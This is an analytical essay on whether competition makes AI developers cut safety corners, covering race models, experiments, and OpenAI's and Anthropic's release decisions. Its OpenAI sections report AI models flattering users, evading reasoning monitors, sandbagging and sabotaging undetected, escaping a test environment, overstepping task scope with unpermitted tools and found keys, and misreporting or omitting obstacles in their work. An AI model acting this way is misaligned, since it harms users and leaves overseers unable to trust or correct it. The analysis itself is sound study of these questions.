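Armstrong and colleagues assume that coming first is worth a great deal and coming second is worth nothing. Askell and colleagues assume only a moderate advantage for whoever is first, and they acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better. They also consider a race that never ends, in which companies try to stay ahead. The history of chatbots so far looks more like this endless race. Google launched after OpenAI and recovered, which could not happen in a race with a single prize.

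The models also assume that safety work slows developers down. Sometimes it does, but the fine-tuning that made LaMDA's replies safer also made them more sensible, and developers would do that kind of safety work even in a fierce race. The assumption is more realistic for work that protects only outsiders, such as making it harder for a few users to misuse a model, because that work is much less likely to attract customers.

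Neither model includes customers who leave after a failure, and only Han and colleagues include a simple inspector. If customers and courts punished unsafe work heavily enough, racing would not be worthwhile. But Askell and colleagues doubt that customers and courts would do so if AI advanced in a sudden leap. A company with a system years ahead of everyone else's would have little need for customers' approval, and liability cannot deter a company that expects no one to be able to enforce it after a disaster.

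The milder view therefore fits today's chatbots and search tools better, because companies expect to sell them for years and many of their failures are visible. The harsher models fit a company that believes it is close to building something decisive, even if it is wrong, because its choices depend on what it believes.

### An experiment with a small prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of Han's race, for money. Each participant played a company racing against one other. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. About 44% of those in the main analysis were South African, and the average age was 28.5.

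In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

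A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the winner had chosen it every round. Each player could see the other's moves, progress and risk.

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group. From the second round onwards, they chose it 64% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups showed no difference. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in the other two. The amount of risk participants took when choosing between gambles beforehand did not predict how they played.

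The prize may explain why such different maximum risks had similar effects. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once and the other never responds, that player wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, even in the group with a 90% maximum risk. The player's expected reward rises to about 99 points, which gives a rival who sees the unsafe choice a reason to copy it.

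Players tended to follow their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and just missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

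The evidence that falling behind made players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect appeared mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite, with players taking slightly more risk when they were in front. The researchers also had not planned the analyses of rivals and race position in advance.

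The experiment shows that many people will take risks to win a race even without a taste for gambling. It cannot show that competition caused this, because nobody played without a rival. The players' choices also differed from a company's decision in several ways. There were no customers, regulators or colleagues to object, the prize was £2, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Real companies have more to lose, but they can also leave others to bear part of the damage, so it is unclear whether they would be more or less careful.

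### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Their field is unusually good for studying competition because they deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and several objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 first-time structures from this archive.

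They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited nearly the same protein when the first team's version became public. This shows that both teams were working on it at once, but it misses rivals at an earlier stage. They also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations scientists could have expected it to bring, using only facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

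Hill and Stein then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists took two and a half months less to get from collecting the data to depositing the structure. These structures also scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index, based on how detailed the data were and how well the finished model fitted them.

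Because promising proteins might be harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty. This made little difference. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide range of proteins and care less about being first. The structural-genomics groups published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists.

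Structural-genomics groups and other laboratories did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins, but the difference in quality grew as the proteins' potential rose. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the other laboratories spent less time on them. If promising proteins are equally hard for both, the difference between the groups measures the effect of competition. On that assumption, competition made the other laboratories finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

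Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less to finish but were not measurably worse, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein answer that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and that many who feared one never turned out to be in a race. This is plausible because the teams work in secret. In a survey experiment that supports this explanation, researchers who read that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

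The lost quality matters because about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not detailed enough to meet a suggested standard for designing drugs. Later teams usually made up most of the loss by solving the same protein's structure again. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

This evidence that competition makes skilled people rush is better than the experiment's, because it comes from years of real work with careers at stake. AI researchers also compete to be first, and the most valuable models probably attract the most rivals, as the most promising proteins do. But biology laboratories do not face lawsuits from people who use a poor protein structure, so they may have less reason than AI companies to be careful.

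The comparison is also limited because some harms from AI products, such as deaths, cannot be undone. A better protein structure can replace a poor one, much as Google could correct its advice about eating rocks. If racing lowers quality by a similar amount in AI, the harm could be much larger where errors cannot be corrected.

### When competition improves quality

Competition can also make products better. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2005 study by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found an inverted-U relation: more competition was associated with more innovation up to a point, and with less beyond it. New or better products can benefit customers, but the study does not show whether the products were safer.

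Competition should improve safety most where customers can compare products. A company that can show its chatbot gives fewer wrong answers may win users from a rival, but few customers would notice extra work to protect people who don't use the product. Google's AI Overviews fit this pattern loosely. In Oumi's tests, their answers became more accurate, but the cited sources fully supported a smaller share of the correct ones. Users are more likely to notice a wrong answer than a weak source, so a company trying to please them would have more reason to improve the answers. No one has shown that competition caused either change.

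## OpenAI's release decisions from GPT-2 to GPT-6.1

OpenAI has made release decisions both as a newcomer and as a market leader. It sold nothing in early 2019, entered the chatbot market with ChatGPT in November 2022 and led that market by 2025. Its caution has not grown steadily, as would be expected if companies become more cautious when they have more customers to lose. It held back a model in 2019, hurried several out between 2022 and 2025, and cancelled one in 2026.

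### GPT-2 and the charge of seeking publicity

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and shared its biggest models early with selected partners. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This approach, called staged release, lets a developer see how a few people use a model before many more can.

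Some researchers, including Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The delay did little to limit access to the technology. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI's behaviour alone cannot show whether the critics were right. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it gave up no revenue by withholding the model, and a laboratory that only wanted publicity might have done the same. Fear of losing customers cannot explain the delay, because OpenAI had none, but genuine worry about misuse probably can. Some of the people most involved, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later left to found Anthropic, and OpenAI's later decisions may partly reflect who stayed.

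### Less time for safety testing

By the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, which the newspaper's sources blamed on competition. Some testers of the new o3 model had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

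OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can save time when testers already know what to look for, but it helps less with unexpected abilities, which people may discover only after using a model for weeks. METR, which evaluates AI models, also said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

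The following month, OpenAI opened a web page with regularly updated test results, including how often its models hallucinate and how easily people can get around their safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the page as a response to claims that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously. Publishing results helps outsiders criticise a release but doesn't give testers more time.

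These reports conflict with the idea that incumbents are more cautious. OpenAI apparently spent less time on testing than in 2022, even though it had far more users to lose. It also had stronger competitors, which made waiting riskier.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to flatter and agree.

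OpenAI explained the mistake in a post a week later. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People often like replies that agree with them, so training on these ratings rewarded flattery. It also weakened the effect of OpenAI's main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had only this vague complaint to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

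On April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block future launches, even when it could not measure them well and other results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and let some users try updates early.

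Fear of disappointing customers did little to prevent the release of the flawed product, because customers in the trial liked it. Flattery can please users even when it harms them, unlike a false answer, which disappoints users who discover it. OpenAI acted quickly once the behaviour became a public embarrassment, but nothing in the trial had indicated that users would object.

### Agents that left their test environments

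By 2026, OpenAI was building agents that could run code, browse the web and work for long periods without supervision, and its failures were of a different kind. In July 2026, a security test of OpenAI's models turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access on its research computers, then let this work restart in stages.

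On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected systems from only a general goal. OpenAI defines the level in its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on what tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that Astra had not taken part in the attack.

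OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

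OpenAI said in its public policy newsletter that the pause did not cover all research, training or customer products. According to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Liu also reported that some commenters online suspected the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether these suspicions were right.

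OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It gave the model first to customers in a programme called Daybreak and then released it more widely, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

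GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses other models to check that reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI still released the model, with additional monitoring, arguing that it had evaded the monitors mostly when told to and was less likely overall to break the rules.

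OpenAI's leaders seemed torn between speed and caution. Brockman told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was a "generational leap" and might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to defend against other dangerous AI, but that this must not excuse recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman then raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). If rivals agreed, OpenAI could slow down without falling behind.

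### The second pause and the cancelled model

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. One group had found developer keys for retrieving Department of Education data, though it gathered only public information. Another had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) adds that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

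Within hours, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The weekend before, its agents had escaped from a secure test environment (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*), despite the security upgrades OpenAI had made since the Hugging Face attack.

On Monday, September 28, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at doing tasks without human help. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) followed The Wall Street Journal in calling it a cancellation, but noted that a later launch was still possible. The next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2 Astra.

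Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and had got worse in two ways. It gave misleading accounts of what it had and had not done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks, using outside tools and services without asking permission.

Jain linked the problem to persistence, which also makes agents useful. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a meeting room and the booking system rejects the request. A less persistent agent would report the failure, but a more persistent one might find a colleague's password in a shared file and use it to book the room. If it then reported only that it had booked the room, the user would not know anything was wrong. The two regressions are therefore worse together, because honest reports are one of the main ways people learn that an agent has overstepped.

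OpenAI's public account did not include how often GPT-6.1 Astra did these things or what result would have been good enough. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision. He compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

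### GPT-6.2 and the competition

OpenAI's rivals released several strong models that autumn. It also kept releasing smaller models of its own, including others in the 6.1 series.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 28 | holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| October 12 | | Meta introduces Muse Wonder |
| October 26 | publishes safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra | |
| October 28 | | Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
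| November 9 | | Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 17 | releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |
| November 18 | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The firm ranked it third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, the firm had ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, so OpenAI spent part of the autumn without the top-ranked model. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done better.

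OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the running cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also cut its input and output prices by 20%.

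According to OpenAI's summary of the safety results, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent might deliver a financial model without mentioning that it could not open one of the spreadsheets. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, discusses this behavior on a separate page, under the name "blocker deception".

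OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in actual use. The new models had also become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. Mowshowitz, an AI writer who already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground.

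OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported what it had done, and soon afterwards released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at a related kind of honesty. The two decisions are compatible if the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra was much smaller, or if staying within scope mattered more to OpenAI. But OpenAI has given no comparable figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether OpenAI relaxed the standard.

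### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Some evidence supports OpenAI's own explanation that the model fell short of its safety standards. The decision was consistent with its promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to let a model's bad behaviour block its launch. OpenAI had also accepted expensive delays in August, when its published framework required them. However, that framework leaves OpenAI some freedom. For example, it can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

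Concern for customers would have led to the same decision. Someone who lets an agent use their email and files is harmed directly if it does more than they allowed and then hides it. GPT-6.1 Astra's flaws were therefore product defects as well as risks to others, and customers would probably have noticed some of them. Customers are much less likely to notice that a model can evade OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra despite that flaw. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI being stricter about flaws that customers can see, though the omissions in GPT-6.2's reports fit less well because customers could discover those too.

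OpenAI stopped training after both sets of incidents, even though Hugging Face and the government agencies were harmed as outsiders rather than as its customers. A company has some reason to care about harm to outsiders when the victims are well known and can trace the harm to it. By September, another incident involving an OpenAI agent would have looked like part of a pattern, so the same flaw posed a greater risk to OpenAI's reputation than it had in the spring.

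OpenAI faced political pressure both for and against restraint. Members of Congress wanted stronger controls, and an article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, discussed a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. AI executives, including Brockman, were due at the White House on September 29, the day after OpenAI held back the model, and restraint may have looked useful just before that meeting. But Trump had said that the US would not be "putting on brakes", so he was not demanding a delay.

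Lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to a week so that it could launch before a Google event. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected, anyone harmed by the model could have used those objections in court. No one at OpenAI has publicly cited this legal risk as a reason for its decision.

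OpenAI was probably already working on a better model when it held back GPT-6.1, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks later. A company that delays a model in this situation loses only the extra revenue the model would have earned before its replacement arrived. The safety concerns could still have been real, but acting on them would have cost OpenAI much less than if it had no replacement coming.

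A shortage of computing power could have had a similar effect. On September 11, Siddiqui reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because existing users were using Astra so heavily. A company that is turning customers away gains less from making its product more attractive. It is unclear how long the shortage lasted, and a more efficient model might have helped relieve it.

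OpenAI most likely became more cautious because of real safety concerns. Its products could do more damage than before, the summer's public incidents had made the concerns more urgent, and the coming replacement made them easier to act on. Market position alone explains less. OpenAI already led the chatbot market in 2025, when testers complained of having only days to do their work. By the summer of 2026 its overall position was arguably weaker, since Liu reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic.

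### What the decision cost

No published figure isolates the revenue OpenAI lost by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but we can estimate it roughly. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion averaged about $515 million a week. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October and the model had raised revenue by 2% until GPT-6.2 replaced it five weeks later, the company would have earned about $50 million more. A 10% rise would have added about $260 million. These percentages are guesses, but either sum would be small compared with OpenAI's ordinary spending, which contributed to an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter.

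The greater harm may have been to OpenAI's standing with investors and business customers. Some shareholders were already disappointed in August that its revenue had grown only 18% from the previous quarter, much more slowly than Anthropic's. In early September, Constellation Research thought OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. A business that chose Claude or Gemini in October might not switch back in November, though OpenAI's price cuts gave it a reason to. There is no public evidence of how many businesses switched back.

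In one respect, competition makes it easier to skip a flawed model, because the company loses less revenue. When companies replace their best models every few weeks, each model has only a short time to earn money, so the gain G from launching it now is smaller. OpenAI could skip GPT-6.1 Astra because it had another model nearly ready. If that model had shown the same flaws just as badly, skipping it too would have meant waiting months instead of weeks and losing much more revenue.

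## Anthropic's withheld models and safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic has marketed itself on safety since its founding in 2021. Delaying a release can help it attract customers and recruits who prefer a careful company. A failure can damage it more than the same failure would damage a rival, because it looks like hypocrisy as well as a mistake. Both effects encourage caution, but they also make Anthropic's motives hard to judge, since a company that profits from looking careful might delay some releases even if it cared only about money.

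### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began offering Claude to outsiders in early 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision on a podcast in February 2026, saying the company was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. His stated worry was about how other companies would react, whereas Google had worried about what LaMDA would write, and OpenAI had worried in 2019 about what people would do with GPT-2.

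He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Nobody can say how much money it cost. Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot, and ChatGPT came to lead that market. But Anthropic went on to sell mainly to businesses, and by the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was well above OpenAI's. So the delay probably lost it much of the consumer market but did no lasting damage.

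Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude probably did not prevent a race. If Altman rushed ChatGPT out because he feared Anthropic's chatbot, as Reuters' sources said, Anthropic put itself at a disadvantage by waiting and still helped start the race it feared. Releasing Claude that summer might have started a race sooner, and would have given Google and OpenAI a few months less to prepare.

Some people who followed Anthropic closely took the 2022 decision as a sign that the company had a policy of never releasing a model better than those already public. If there was such a policy, it had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised that it beat OpenAI's best model on common tests.

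### Restraint as a costly signal

Any company can say it cares about safety, so outsiders need a way to tell which ones mean it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, applies the idea of a costly signal from the study of international relations. A costly signal is an action that shows intent because someone who did not mean it would lose by taking it. The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost.

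| Kind of cost | How it works | Example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | the company loses face later if it breaks a promise | publishing a rule against releasing a model without safeguards |
| Sunk costs | the company pays at the start and cannot get the money back | paying outsiders for months of testing |
| Installment costs | the company keeps paying over time and cannot get the money back | losing sales for as long as a model stays off the market |
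| Reducible costs | the company pays at the start but may recover the money | research on more interpretable models, which may also improve the product |

"Decoding Intentions" classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude under installment costs. It argued that by waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, such as Google's "green lane" for faster safety reviews. OpenAI had also sent a signal by publishing a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, but the paper said the excitement over ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison of the two companies led to a dispute with Altman.

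The more the market rewards a company for delaying a model, the less the delay reveals about its motives, because companies that care only about money become more likely to delay too. Suppose that a delay costs $50 million in lost sales. One company cares about safety and would pay up to $80 million to avoid speeding up a race, while another cares only about money. If looking careful is worth $10 million in new business, only the first company delays, and customers can infer that it cares about safety. If looking careful is worth $60 million, both companies delay, and customers can't tell which one cares about safety.

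Anthropic probably gained little from looking careful when it held back a chatbot in 2022. Few people had heard of the company and it did not announce the decision, so it could not have won many customers by it. The decision is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but it was a poor signal at the time because it could not reassure competitors who didn't know about it.

### Could Anthropic have launched in 2022?

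If Anthropic could not have launched Claude, it gave up little by waiting, and the delay is weak evidence of its intentions. One possible obstacle was the cost of computing power. Altman estimated in December 2022 that ChatGPT cost a few cents per conversation. At three cents each, a million users having five conversations a day would cost about $55 million a year, and 100 million users would cost about $5.5 billion. Anthropic had raised about $700 million by then. It could not have afforded to serve as many users as ChatGPT did, but it could have afforded to launch with a waiting list or as a paid service for businesses.

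Claude may also have been unfinished, though as with LaMDA, this is hard to separate from the decision to wait. ChatGPT was unfinished too when OpenAI released it, and Anthropic could have released Claude in a similar state because it had few customers to lose.

Publicity is a weak explanation for Anthropic's restraint in 2022, but it better explains how often the company has mentioned the episode since. Amodei told the story again about four months before Anthropic announced a draft filing for a sale of shares. By then, the episode had become part of the company's case that it can be trusted.

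### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's next well-known act of restraint was public from the start. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not make the model generally available. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations, including Amazon Web Services (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026).

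Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A model that finds such flaws helps whoever uses it first, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to have a head start over attackers. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the decision, was persuaded by this argument (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never published such an account for a model it was not selling.

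The restriction was also good for business. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had built a model that was well ahead of its competitors' in Anthropic's own tests, and had found a way to work more closely with some of the biggest companies in business technology. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told the magazine that Glasswing was both a responsible safety measure and good brand-building. This matches the case in the example above where a company gains at least as much from looking careful as it gives up.

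A shortage of computing power could also have favored limiting access, since a company that cannot serve everyone loses less by serving only a few. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has since committed roughly $800 billion to computing and will need more. That suggests computing power was scarce, but not that scarcity decided who could use Mythos. The security argument alone would have justified limiting access, because the flaws were real and Anthropic could not have taken back the help a public model gave attackers.

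On June 2, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. By September 1, the public could use Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic was by then restricting what most people could ask the model to do, rather than who could use it. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to an older model, while Mythos answers more of them for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

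### How rivals responded

*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) notes that when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it predicted that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra three months later, so the first part of the prediction came true early if Astra counts as such a model. The second part did not come true for Astra, because OpenAI gave it to selected customers first and added safeguards against hacking. In October, Google likewise opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

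The government was also pressing companies to limit access, so imitation may not be the only reason for this pattern. OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article of October 2026. OpenAI's own framework also required strong safeguards for Astra. Staged release would probably have become more common in 2026 even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone.

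### The withdrawal that the government forced

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to the same Lawfare article. CSET called this use of export controls unprecedented.

Anthropic had no choice about the 19-day withdrawal, so it is not evidence of the company's own caution about releases and should not count as a costly signal. It may still have influenced later decisions. Once a government has shown that it can remove a model overnight, a company has more reason to restrict a risky model itself and keep some control over the terms of the restriction.

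### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

By the time it withheld Mythos, Anthropic had already loosened its written promises. An earlier version of its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea of such policies with the evaluator METR in 2023, explains that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they could not proceed without them.

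Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic has revised the details several times since. As of a December 2 update, its website still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as current.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it reasons that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

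Critics replied that Anthropic had taken back its most important promise, and that the new policy has no test that a model must pass before release. Their criticism has some merit because Anthropic gave up the promise before anyone had exploited it, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A promise to pause is also most useful as a signal when keeping it would hurt the company, and a company that drops it as that moment approaches shows that the promise had not fully bound it. But a promise that everyone expects a company to break is a weak safeguard, and Anthropic at least changed the text before it needed to break the promise.

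### When Anthropic's rules require a delay

An appendix to the policy contains the promises that depend on competitors. Most of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. If a normal year's work made training nine times as effective, a year at double pace would make it 81 times as effective.

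| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
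| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless or secretive | no specific promise to delay |

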